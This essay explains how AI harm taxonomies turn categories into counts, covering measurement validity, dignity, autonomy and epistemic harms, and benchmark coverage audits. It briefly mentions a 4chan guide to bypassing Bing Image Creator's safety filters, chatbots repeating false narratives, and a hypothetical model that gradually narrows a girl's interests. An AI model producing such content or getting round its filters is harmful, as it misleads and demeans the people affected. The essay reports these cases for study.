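# How harm taxonomies decide which AI failures get measured

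## What is a harm taxonomy, and how does a category become a number?

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that AI systems can cause, with a definition for each. Researchers use these lists to decide what to test a model for. People who maintain incident databases use them to sort reports, and lawmakers and AI companies use them to decide what developers must disclose or check before a release. Many taxonomies exist, and they differ in which harms get their own category. These differences affect the counts, because an analyst who tallies AI harms by category can't separately count a harm that has no category of its own.

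The field uses some words more strictly than everyday English does. A *harm* is a setback to the interests or standing of a person, group or society, such as an injury, a lost job or a humiliation. A *hazard* is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. A chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard, and the illness of a patient who follows its advice is a harm. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Databases and laws define the term differently, so the same event may count as an incident under one definition and not under another.

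The other terms come from measurement theory in the social sciences. A *construct* is the abstract thing researchers want to measure, such as dependence on a chatbot. They can't observe dependence directly, so they pick an *indicator*, an observable quantity that stands for it, such as hours of use. *Construct validity* is how well the indicator captures the construct. A translator who keeps a chatbot open all day scores high on hours without being dependent in any worrying sense, while a person who consults it for two minutes before every personal decision scores low. Hours of use would therefore have poor construct validity, even if the software logged them accurately.

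### The main families of taxonomy

Taxonomies differ mostly in what they were built from. For *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) read 172 articles and frameworks on harms from algorithmic systems and grouped the descriptions into five themes. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) wanted to survey existing safety tests for generative AI and needed a list of risks to sort them by. They merged earlier taxonomies into six areas.

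| Taxonomy | Category | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Representational | Systems reinforce the subordination of social groups, for example by stereotyping or erasing them |
| | Allocative | Systems withhold opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups, as in hiring or housing |
| | Quality of service | Systems fail more often for some groups, as when speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers |
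| | Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency |
| | Social system | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Representation and toxicity | Systems misrepresent groups or produce abusive or hateful content |
| | Misinformation | Inaccurate or misleading output leads people to false beliefs |
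| | Information and safety | Systems leak or infer private or hazardous information |
| | Malicious use | Systems make fraud, weapons work and other attacks cheaper or easier |
| | Human autonomy and integrity | Systems compromise human agency or get around meaningful human control |
| | Socioeconomic and environmental | Systems widen inequality or damage employment, innovation or the environment |

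The two lists can place the same harm at different levels. Weidinger and colleagues gave autonomy a top-level area, with entries for manipulation and overreliance. In the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, "loss of autonomy" is a specific harm two levels down, under interpersonal harms, and "dignity loss" appears only in brackets, as an example of an emotional harm. Neither list has a main heading for dignity. An analyst who reports results by main heading would therefore publish a figure for autonomy only when using Weidinger and colleagues' list, and would not publish one for dignity with either list.

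A third family starts from recorded events. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of cases involving AI and automation. It lists nine harm types and 69 specific harms. Across this taxonomy and the eight others the paper compares it with, physical harm appears in seven and autonomy in four.

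Other authors classify how systems misbehave. One such scheme has four categories: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Shelby and colleagues judged that such schemes help auditors look for faults but often do little to help anticipate who gets hurt. In the terms above, they are closer to lists of hazards than to lists of harms.

Shelby and colleagues also cautioned that any taxonomy draws action to certain issues over others. They wrote that it would be a mistake to treat theirs as comprehensive or to use it to quantify the total harm a system does, but people still go on to count by category.

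### From category to number

Weidinger and colleagues described a directed evaluation as choosing a target, turning it into an observable metric, taking the measurement, and then judging the result against some standard. These steps can be divided further. Someone names a category, defines it, gives it an indicator, finds a data source and a unit of counting, and finally sets a threshold or a weight. Cases can drop out or change into something else at every step.

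*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. An ideal system would follow consistent principles, have no overlapping boxes and leave nothing out. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met these requirements and doubted that any could. Because no list is complete, most include a residual box such as "other", "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". Cases in that box still add to the total, but the count doesn't show whether they are many different problems or one problem repeated.

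Designers of large systems know this and manage it. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to report causes of death and illness, uses "not elsewhere classified" throughout but never at the top level, so that uncertainty does not pile up on a single disease. Deciding what stays in the residual category is harder. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes the Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations, which had 77 "not elsewhere classified" groups for jobs held by too few people to get their own code. Under that rule a prime minister is a residual case, and a disease list with the same rule would treat a rare case of bubonic plague the same way. Early in the AIDS epidemic, when one name for the disease was "gay-related immune deficiency", the cases of patients infected through blood transfusions also stayed unclassified for several years because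 they did not fit the name. A numerical rule for admitting categories can also become circular, because a harm without a category is recorded less often and so may never reach the number of cases needed to get one.

New categories make things visible. Much of nurses' work never appeared in the medical record, and hospitals included its cost in the price of the room. Nursing researchers at the University of Iowa then drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions, which gave hospitals a way to compare that work and plan for it. One drawback Bowker and Star noted is that making work visible also makes the workers easier to monitor. Naming an intervention also did not always make it countable. Humour is on the list, but it is unclear whether a sarcastic remark at the bedside qualifies.

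A definition determines which cases are counted. Abercrombie and colleagues defined harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties", and on a strict reading it is unclear whether a system's own user is a third party. Their coders mark a harm as "actual" only when public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as "potential" when the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. Harms that victims seldom describe in public will therefore tend to be recorded as "potential" or not at all. Definitions can also overlap. Shelby and colleagues list doxxing, the publication of someone's private details, under both technology-facilitated violence and privacy violations, so a tally must either count one case twice or leave the coder to choose a category.

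Teams can test whether coders apply definitions consistently. In early 2024 the AIAAIC group produced over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. The group revised its definitions where coders disagreed, though it did not expect alpha ever to reach 1. Even perfect agreement would not show that a definition is good, because coders can apply a bad one consistently.

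*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Researchers who argue over fairness formulas may be disagreeing about values, and more careful measurement won't resolve that kind of disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that anyone measuring such a construct state which understanding they have adopted, a request that applies equally to dignity or autonomy.

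**Choosing an indicator.** Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the known harms of automated decisions to this step. Their starting point is a simple case, a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*th reading is

ĥₙ = *h* + εₙ

where εₙ is the error in that reading. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*, and more data gives a better answer. When the heights come from dating profiles the errors no longer cancel, because people overstate their height and men overstate it more than women do. With a construct such as socioeconomic status there is a further assumption to make, since the analyst must say how the construct relates to something observable. The crudest choice is to set status equal to income, which ranks a wealthy artist with a low income as poor. Collecting more income data will not correct that ranking.

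The examples that Jacobs and Wallach go through have a family resemblance:

- Some American health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest care *needs* and used care *costs* instead. Black patients with the same needs had run up lower costs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.
- COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new *arrest* within two years. That definition takes in false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest.
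- Some school districts score teachers by changes in pupils' test results. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next.

In each case somebody was already collecting the easy quantity, which largely explains its appeal. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives another example, using past salary to measure employee quality, which carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score. Tests of language models have had the same problem. Weidinger and colleagues cite a stereotyping test that relied on associations between pairs of words, some harmful and others innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

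Researchers can catch a bad indicator by checking its reliability and its construct validity. The teacher's scores fail on *reliability*, which requires repeated measurements to come out about the same if the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, some of which would raise these questions about using hours of use to measure dependence: Do hours cover everything that dependence involves? Do they agree with other, established measures of dependence? Do they also reflect something else, such as workload? Do they predict the expected effects of dependence, such as distress when the service goes down? The answers are matters of degree, and an indicator can do well on one question and badly on another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to a newer kind of instrument, language models that researchers use as judges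 in evaluations.

Bowker and Star borrow the phrase "the substitution of precision for validity" to describe figures that become more exact while nobody asks what they measure.

Every data source leaves out some cases, for reasons particular to that source. Bowker and Star describe how a death certificate that the family will see may record syphilis as heart failure, or suicide as a stroke. Some countries therefore use two documents, a public one for the funeral and an anonymous one for the statistics. The AIAAIC Repository draws on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports, so it misses cases that nobody wrote up. Its maintainers can't rely on companies to fill the gap because, as Abercrombie and colleagues point out, developers have little incentive to acknowledge problems unless the law requires it.

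The unit of measurement matters as much as the source. Weidinger and colleagues proposed measuring each risk at three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on society. For misinformation, that could mean the share of a model's answers that are false, the share of readers who come to believe them, or the level of public trust in shared media. These measures use different units, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. If the unit is the incident, the data will leave out some harms entirely. Shelby and colleagues observed that societal harms do not necessarily arise from a single incident. Some build up through many small effects, with no single event to record.

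**Setting a threshold or weight.** A measured value means little until someone decides what is "safe enough", and Weidinger and colleagues are clear that this decision is partly a moral one. Someone must also decide how many false alarms one missed case is worth, and whether a single score should cover everyone, since an average can hide poor results for one group. Weights matter again when someone combines harms. Abercrombie and colleagues recommend risk models that account for both the likelihood of an incident and its expected harm. If such a model multiplies the two and estimates likelihood from past records, a harm with no recorded cases scores zero whatever its weight. A threshold also changes how developers behave. Once they train towards a test, it becomes a poorer guide to what it was supposed to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

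### A harm that is easy to count

Road injuries show how a category becomes a number in good conditions. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The cars had driven 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers over that distance and 185 for Waymo, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

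Robotaxi crashes have nearly everything needed to measure a harm statistically. Each crash has a time, a place and identifiable victims. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven gives a rate that can be compared with that of human drivers, and outsiders can check the result with their own data. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

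Even for crashes, the steps from category to number affect the figures. The 82% refers to crashes that caused injury and the 68% to reported crashes, over different distances, so both can be right. Loupia's headline refers to 841 *injuries* avoided and the summary to 841 *crashes with injuries*, which differ because one crash can injure several people. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. People can still argue productively about these details because they agree on what a crash is. It is harder to count cases of someone slowly losing the habit of thinking a problem through, because the loss has no specific date, the person may not notice it, and it is not obvious whether to divide by users, conversations or years.

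### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two harms each have 1,000 true cases in a year. The first is voice-clone fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money. The second is the gradual loss of independent judgement among people who rely on a chatbot. A case enters the record only if somebody recognises it as harm, somebody reports it, and somebody traces it to AI. Each chance below applies only to the cases that passed the previous step.

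| Invented figures | Voice-clone fraud: chance | Cases left | Loss of independent judgement: chance | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Recognised | 0.8 | 800 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Reported | 0.25 | 200 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Traced to AI | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 1 |

The record then shows 100 cases of fraud and 1 of lost judgement, and a reader who takes it at face value will conclude that fraud is a hundred times as common. If the taxonomy has no category for lost judgement, that one case is left out or, at best, counted under "other".

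The direction of the invented figures is plausible. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues included both harms in their taxonomy, with voice impersonation scams under fraud and the loss of skills through excessive use under overreliance. They could point to real cases of the scams but marked the loss of skills as hypothetical.

Without the missing category, no cases would be counted, however often people recognised and reported them. But adding it raises the count only from 0 to 1. With the category in place, the count would rise to 8 if people recognised lost judgement as readily as fraud. Equal reporting alone would raise it to 5, and equal tracing alone to between 2 and 3. Because these factors multiply, it would take all three together to reach 100 (8 × 5 × 2.5).

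A count this small also varies a lot by chance. If each of the 1,000 cases independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recorded, about 37% of years will have no entries, and a reader could easily conclude that the problem had gone away. A single entry also isn't enough to tell how many cases occurred, because it could come from 1,000 cases with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being recorded or from 10 cases with a one-in-ten chance. To estimate the true number, an analyst has to divide the recorded count by that chance, which has to come from outside the record, for instance from a survey that includes people who never reported anything.

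## What are dignity, autonomy and epistemic harms, and why are they hard to count?

A *dignity harm* is treatment that denies or lowers a person's standing as an equal, whether or not it causes material loss. An *autonomy harm* is damage to a person's ability to form and act on their own values and choices. An *epistemic harm* is damage to what people know, to their ability to judge, or to their standing as sources of knowledge. These harms are hard to count because the people affected may not notice them, unlike fraud victims, who usually find out that their money is gone. Philosophers also disagree about what exactly has been lost.

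### Dignity

The usual legal account of harm leaves little room for dignity. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* starts from that account, in which one person harms another by invading the other's interests, and people have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Some interests, such as health and enough money, are needs that almost any life plan depends on. Others are long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. A strong desire alone does not create an interest. Football fans with no bet on a match may long for their team to win, but Feinberg thinks few of them have a real stake in the result, so a defeat disappoints them without harming them.

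This account suits counting, because an analyst can look for the interest and check whether it was damaged. But it does not fit a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, which Healey (2017) discusses in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. A man lets himself into someone's empty home with burglary keys that leave no mark on the lock, and naps in the owner's bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas and leaves everything clean. The owner has lost nothing, yet most people would agree that the man wronged them.

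One response is to posit a special interest in having certain acts count as wrongs unless we consent to them. Healey objects that this only renames what needs explaining, since nobody has shown how such an interest makes a life go better. He argues instead that people's interests in privacy and autonomy give them good reason to reject any general rule that would let strangers use their beds. They can therefore expect strangers to keep out, and an intruder violates that expectation even when he sets back none of their interests. If Healey is right, an analyst who checks each case for a setback will miss some real wrongs. A definition of harm that covers standing as well as interests can include them.

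Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity offers another explanation. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never simply as a means. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) takes this to require, at least, that everyone affected by an action could rationally consent to it. The man in the bed used the owner's home for his own purposes without giving the owner a chance to agree or refuse.

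Kant's formula applies to any way of using people. *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (Hellman, 2014) addresses the narrower wrong of treating someone as an inferior, and argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans. An action demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of equal concern or respect, and if whoever does it has the power to put them down. Someone without that power can insult but not demean, much as an employee can make demands of a boss but can't give orders. Context determines what an action expresses. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus does not demean them, because no wider system denies teenagers rights and opportunities, and they like sitting there.

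Hellman's main example is Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Parks may not have felt lowered by the rule, but in Hellman's view the city still demeaned her, because it had power over her and its rule expressed that she was not the equal of white passengers. People can also feel humiliated without being demeaned. Hellman cites Rachel Bayefsky's observation that white Southerners complained of humiliation when they had to associate with Black people as equals. They might have scored higher than Parks on a questionnaire about humiliation.

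Hellman finds the same ambiguity in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Chief Justice Warren's opinion drew on psychological research showing that segregation made Black children feel inferior. A court needs data if the wrong lies in that effect, but if it lies in what segregation expresses, the court has to interpret a social practice, and data about feelings can't settle the matter. Anyone who wants to measure dignity harms from AI also has to decide whether the wrong lies in the effect or in what is expressed before picking an indicator.

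*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes a case from 2023. After Microsoft released Bing Image Creator, an image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a guide to bypassing its safety filters and making white supremacist memes circulated on the message board 4chan. Researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, reproduced the abuse and obtained antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda. Such images can lower a group's standing even if none of its members loses a job or sees them. On Hellman's account, it is less clear whether an anonymous poster demeans anyone or only insults them. She counts the ability to mock someone as a form of power, so the answer may depend on how far the images spread and who repeats them.

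### Autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Philosophers disagree mostly about what makes a motive someone's own.

Many philosophers judge autonomy by whether people endorse their own desires. For Harry Frankfurt, a preference is autonomous if the person identifies with it wholeheartedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* tests this view against Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts whatever interests she forms as less important than his. She has no doubts about any of this, so she seems to pass Frankfurt's test, and many feminist philosophers think a test she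 can pass must be wrong. A related problem is that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the person's endorsement of it.

John Christman therefore looks at the desire's history. On his account, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. This test handles many cases of hypnosis but works less well for people whose upbringing also shaped the standards they use to reflect. Paul Benson gives the example of a successful student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she might not have resisted them even if she had been aware of absorbing them.

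Other philosophers judge autonomy by what a person could have chosen. For Susan Brison, autonomy requires a wide enough range of significant options, and clear thinking cannot make up for their absence. A person may drift among many options without endorsing any, or, like a contented prisoner, endorse a life without them.

*Relational* accounts give other people a larger role. In some, relationships are causes, because parents, teachers and friends help a person develop the ability to reflect, and oppressive relationships can stunt it. In others, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people have real power and authority over the choices that direct their lives, so an enslaved person lacks autonomy whatever their state of mind. The families overlap, since Brison's requirement is also relational in that it concerns conditions outside the person's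 head.

The accounts divide most sharply over *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they think they can get. Jon Elster gives the example of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster says this differs from ordinary learning because it happens unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Martha Nussbaum's more serious example is Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who regarded her husband's violence as painful and bad but also as part of a woman's lot. A satisfaction survey can't show whether someone is satisfied because she has what she wants or because she has stopped wanting what she can't have. Philosophers disagree about whether all such preferences lack autonomy. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious norms she really cares about can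 still be choosing autonomously, though to a lesser degree than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) work through a conversation about soccer in which a language model gives informative but biased answers. They class the possible harms as representational, but one harm on their wider list also concerns autonomy, since people may come to consider fewer possibilities for a job, a hobby or their friendships. Suppose a model's answers favour the men's game, and a girl who talks to it most evenings gradually loses interest in playing and now says, sincerely, that she would rather watch.

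Under Frankfurt's test, nothing is wrong if she is wholehearted about her preference. Under Christman's, the answer depends on whether she would disown the preference after learning how it formed. By Brison's standard, she may have lost nothing, because the local team still has a place for her, although she no longer thinks of it. Under a causal relational account, the focus would be on what the chatbot, her coaches and her friends did to her confidence in her own judgement. An auditor with a complete record of the conversations could therefore report a harm or no harm, depending on which account they used.

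### Epistemic harm

Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. Kay and colleagues note that Black feminist scholars had explored similar ideas earlier. *Testimonial injustice* happens when hearers give someone too little credibility because of prejudice against the person's identity. Kay and colleagues give the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

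*Hermeneutical injustice* happens when a society lacks the concepts people need to understand or explain an experience, because those who have the experience had little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly touched her against her will. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had no recognised term for what had happened, gave her reasons as personal, and was refused. In 1975, women who had met to discuss such experiences chose the name "sexual harassment". The claim form had recorded Wood's case, but under "personal", a residual category that hid what it had in common with other women's cases.

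Kay and colleagues apply both ideas to generative AI and distinguish four kinds of injustice:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice**, in which a model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ChatGPT for 100 known false narratives, and it produced 80 of them. One was that the grieving families of the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. GPT-4 produced all 100 two months later.
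- **Manipulative testimonial injustice**, in which people use AI deliberately to discredit others, as with the Bing images. Kay and colleagues include false claims that real evidence is AI-generated. A candidate for Congress in Missouri said this about the video of George Floyd's murder.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance**, in which a model misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret their lives. The image generator Midjourney produced group "selfies" of Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors, all with the same broad American smile.
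- **Hermeneutical access injustice**, in which a model gives some groups worse information than others. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

These cases are better evidence of hazards than of harm. Kay and colleagues call the NewsGuard test a simulation, and it did not measure whether anyone believed the output. The differences between languages are easier to interpret, because people who ask in different languages do get different figures, but counting the differences does not show whose credibility suffered. Epistemic harm also includes more than epistemic injustice. A chatbot can damage knowledge without prejudice against anyone, by giving everyone the same wrong answer or by leaving users less able to check answers themselves.

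Hermeneutical injustice is also relevant to taxonomies, because a list of harm categories is a set of shared concepts. Shelby and colleagues built theirs from published research and acknowledged that there may be many harms scholars have not recognised or articulated. Some missing categories are not injustices in Fricker's sense, because the experiences are simply new. The effect on the record is similar, because people will struggle to report a harm that they cannot name and the form does not list.

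### Six obstacles to counting

Unlike crashes, adaptive preferences, lost skills and declining trust develop over months or years, so there is no obvious single event to count.

People who suffer these harms may not know it. Wood knew that something was wrong but had no word for it, while Elster's fox does not know that his wants have changed. Someone who holds a false belief takes it to be true. Cases go unrecorded when the people affected are unaware of them, and some theorists think that unawareness can also mean there was no harm. According to The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a classical utilitarian would deny that an unfulfilled desire harms people who never learn of it, whereas the philosopher R. M. Hare would allow that it can.

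Most theories treat harm as being worse off than in some comparison case, or baseline, but they disagree about which case to use. Suppose a student can tell true news stories from false ones 60% of the time. After a year of relying on a chatbot, the student gets 65% right, but would have reached 75% by practising without it. The student is five points better off than before, but ten points worse off than they would have been without the chatbot. Seana Shiffrin defines harm without a comparison. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, she sees it as a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes with their will or leaves a severe gulf between the condition and their will. Neither the five-point gain nor the ten-point loss measures that. This is less of a problem for dignity harms, because equal standing is itself the baseline.

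The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that people have understood the term in several ways. The definition an auditor chooses can greatly change the number of harms counted. Uma Narayan proposes treating a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult, without serious cognitive or emotional impairments, whom nobody has literally coerced. An auditor who used that definition would find very few autonomy harms among adult chatbot users. They would find more under a "strong substantive" theory, which holds that a preference for subservience can never be autonomous.

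**Some harms appear only when small effects are added up across many people.** In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) considers people who choose where to live partly because of a mild racial preference. Each choice may look permissible on its own, but together they can do great social harm. Chien and Danks raise the same issue for AI outputs that slightly discourage people from applying for a job. Suppose biased career advice reaches 100,000 women and lowers each one's chance of applying from 20% to 19%. About 1,000 fewer women would apply, and none could show that the advice was the reason. A randomised trial would need roughly 25,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

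**Dignity, autonomy and epistemic harms share no common scale with other harms.** Sociologists use the word *commensuration* for comparing different things by a common metric, as an insurer does when it puts a price on a lost finger. Suppose one version of a model produces a demeaning image in two of every 10,000 requests, and another gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000. Even if both rates are exact, a developer can't say which version is less harmful without deciding how to weigh humiliation against illness. Whoever decides that has considerable power over which harms get attention.

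The table gives a rough judgement of how far each obstacle affects a typical case.

| Obstacle | Dignity | Autonomy | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single event | Seldom: there is often an image or a decision to point to | Often | Seldom for a false answer, often for lost skill or trust |
| No aware victim | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| No agreed baseline | Seldom | Often | Seldom for false beliefs, often for judgement |
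| Disputed concept | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Effects only in aggregate | Sometimes, as with stereotypes | Sometimes | Often, as with public trust |
| No common scale | Often | Often | Often |

Autonomy has the most entries marked "often". False answers are the easiest epistemic harm to count, so researchers can make quick progress by counting them and may leave lost judgement for later.

### Uncounted, hard to count, or not to be traded

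When people say a harm can't be counted, they may mean only that nobody has tried. Nobody had measured the gap between the Turkish and Kurmanji death tolls until researchers asked the same questions in both languages, which required no new theory. People may also mean that counting is hard, as with the girl who stopped wanting to play soccer. Better methods would help in her case, but researchers would still have to choose an account of autonomy.

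Saying that these harms are hard to count may also be a moral claim that nobody should trade them off as quantities. Kant distinguished things that have a price, which an equivalent can replace, from persons, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. If that is right, no amount of convenience for other users makes up for demeaning someone. This view rules out offsetting the harms but still allows counting them. Police forces count murders without supposing that a large enough fall in shoplifting would make up for one. A person with Kantian views could want an accurate tally of demeaning images because every one of them matters. The harder problem for such a person is choosing between two dignity harms when a team can fix only one this month, because refusing to trade dignity for convenience gives no guidance on that choice.

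These harms may also be easier to count than people suppose. Doctors now measure pain and depression, which are private, have no natural unit and once seemed impossible to measure. They routinely ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, patients report how often they have had each of nine problems in the past two weeks, and their answers add up to a score from 0 to 27. Chien and Danks make a similar case for representational harms. Psychologists have already developed and tested scales for stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions, which AI researchers could adapt. But asking users to fill in a survey after every conversation would annoy them and bias the results.

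The comparison shows that private experiences can be measured. It is weaker when victims are unaware of the harm, because people in pain generally know it, whereas people with adaptive preferences will report that they are content. Depression is a more encouraging precedent. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire also includes questions about sleep, appetite and concentration, so it can detect a problem in someone who would not describe themselves as depressed. Indirect questions might similarly detect a loss of independence that people have not noticed.

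Even so, a usable scale does not settle what the harm is. Cartwright and Bradburn argue in *A Theory of Measurement* that measurement requires assigning numbers in a systematic and well-grounded way. Chien and Danks point out that a self-esteem scale measures self-esteem, not the anxiety or depression that may follow when it is low. What counts as depression is also disputed. American psychiatrists excluded most recently bereaved people from the diagnosis of major depression until 2013, when they dropped the exclusion after a long debate. That change could alter a recent widow's diagnosis even if her answers to a depression questionnaire stayed the same.

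Measuring a harm on a scale doesn't settle how much it matters compared with other harms. A health service can't tell from a depression score of 15 on the PHQ-9 whether to treat that patient before one with a broken leg. Researchers who compare the burden of different illnesses have to ask people separately how bad each condition is, and the answers depend partly on whom they ask.

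## Which harms do benchmarks and published measures cover?

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with rules for scoring how an AI system handles them. Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks and other measures for AI harms. Several teams have done *coverage audits*, sorting the existing tests by harm category and counting how many fall in each. All of them found uneven coverage, but they didn't all find the same gaps, because they started from different lists of harms and covered different periods.

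*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early audit. It collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, so its findings are now historical. The team sorted the evaluations into the six areas that Weidinger and colleagues used. Most of the evaluations dealt with text. Only four covered audio output, and the team found none for video. The least covered areas included human autonomy and integrity, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

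Representation and toxicity had much better coverage, with 95 evaluations, but 23% of those measured bias through links between binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes a nurse is a woman. Far fewer evaluations covered age, religion, disability or nationality.

The focus on jobs and gender goes back to Winogender and Winobias, two benchmarks released by separate teams in 2018. They test how well a language model works out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, a model might rely on a stereotype to decide who "she" is, so occupation and gender were sensible things to vary. Developers then reused both benchmarks as general tests of social bias, and OpenAI borrowed the approach for its image generator DALL-E 2. Researchers who later built image tests from scratch also chose gender and occupation. Reusing a test saves time and lets people compare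 models, but in this case it also made a measure of one narrow problem the usual measure of discrimination as a whole.

The number of tests is only a rough guide to coverage, since one good test may be more useful than ten near-copies. A count of zero is easier to interpret because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, it means a safety team has no ready-made tool for that harm. Their search covered only publications in English, and they did not check the quality of the evaluations they found.

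### What a category's label can hide

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, audited a wider range of AI systems and found 791 measures in 257 papers. The study was published in October 2025 but only includes papers collected up to February 2024, so it mostly describes work from before the recent growth in chatbot research.

The team first sorted the measures by eleven ethical principles. Fairness (367 measures), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84) accounted for about 90% of them, with some overlap. The other seven principles had 79 measures between them, of which only 49 assessed how people interact with a system's output. All the measures of dignity, solidarity, and freedom and autonomy were of this kind, so these three principles together had at most 49 measures, or about 6% of the total.

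The team then sorted the same 791 measures by the five harm themes of Shelby and colleagues, and the result looks quite different.

| Harm type | Measures | What many of them measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | Privacy (107 measures), such as how easily someone could identify a person in a dataset |
| Social system | 205 | Transparency (139 measures), such as how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did |
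| Allocative | 198 | Differences between groups in outcomes or errors |
| Representational | 104 | How data, models and outputs depict social groups |
| Quality of service | 53 | Differences between groups in how well the system works |

Interpersonal harm ranks first only because its heading includes privacy violations, which make up nearly half its count. Without those 107 measures, it would have 124 and drop to third. Anyone who saw only the first two columns might miss this and conclude that researchers measure damage to relationships and personal agency more than any other harm. Weidinger and colleagues put leaks of private information under "information and safety", so on their list the same 107 measures would move to that heading.

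The label "social system" is misleading in a similar way. In the taxonomy it includes damage to culture, politics and the economy, but Rismani and colleagues found no measures for any of these. All 205 measures in this category concerned either information or the environment. A score for how complete an explanation is can therefore count as a measure of "social system harm" even though it doesn't measure any effect on society.

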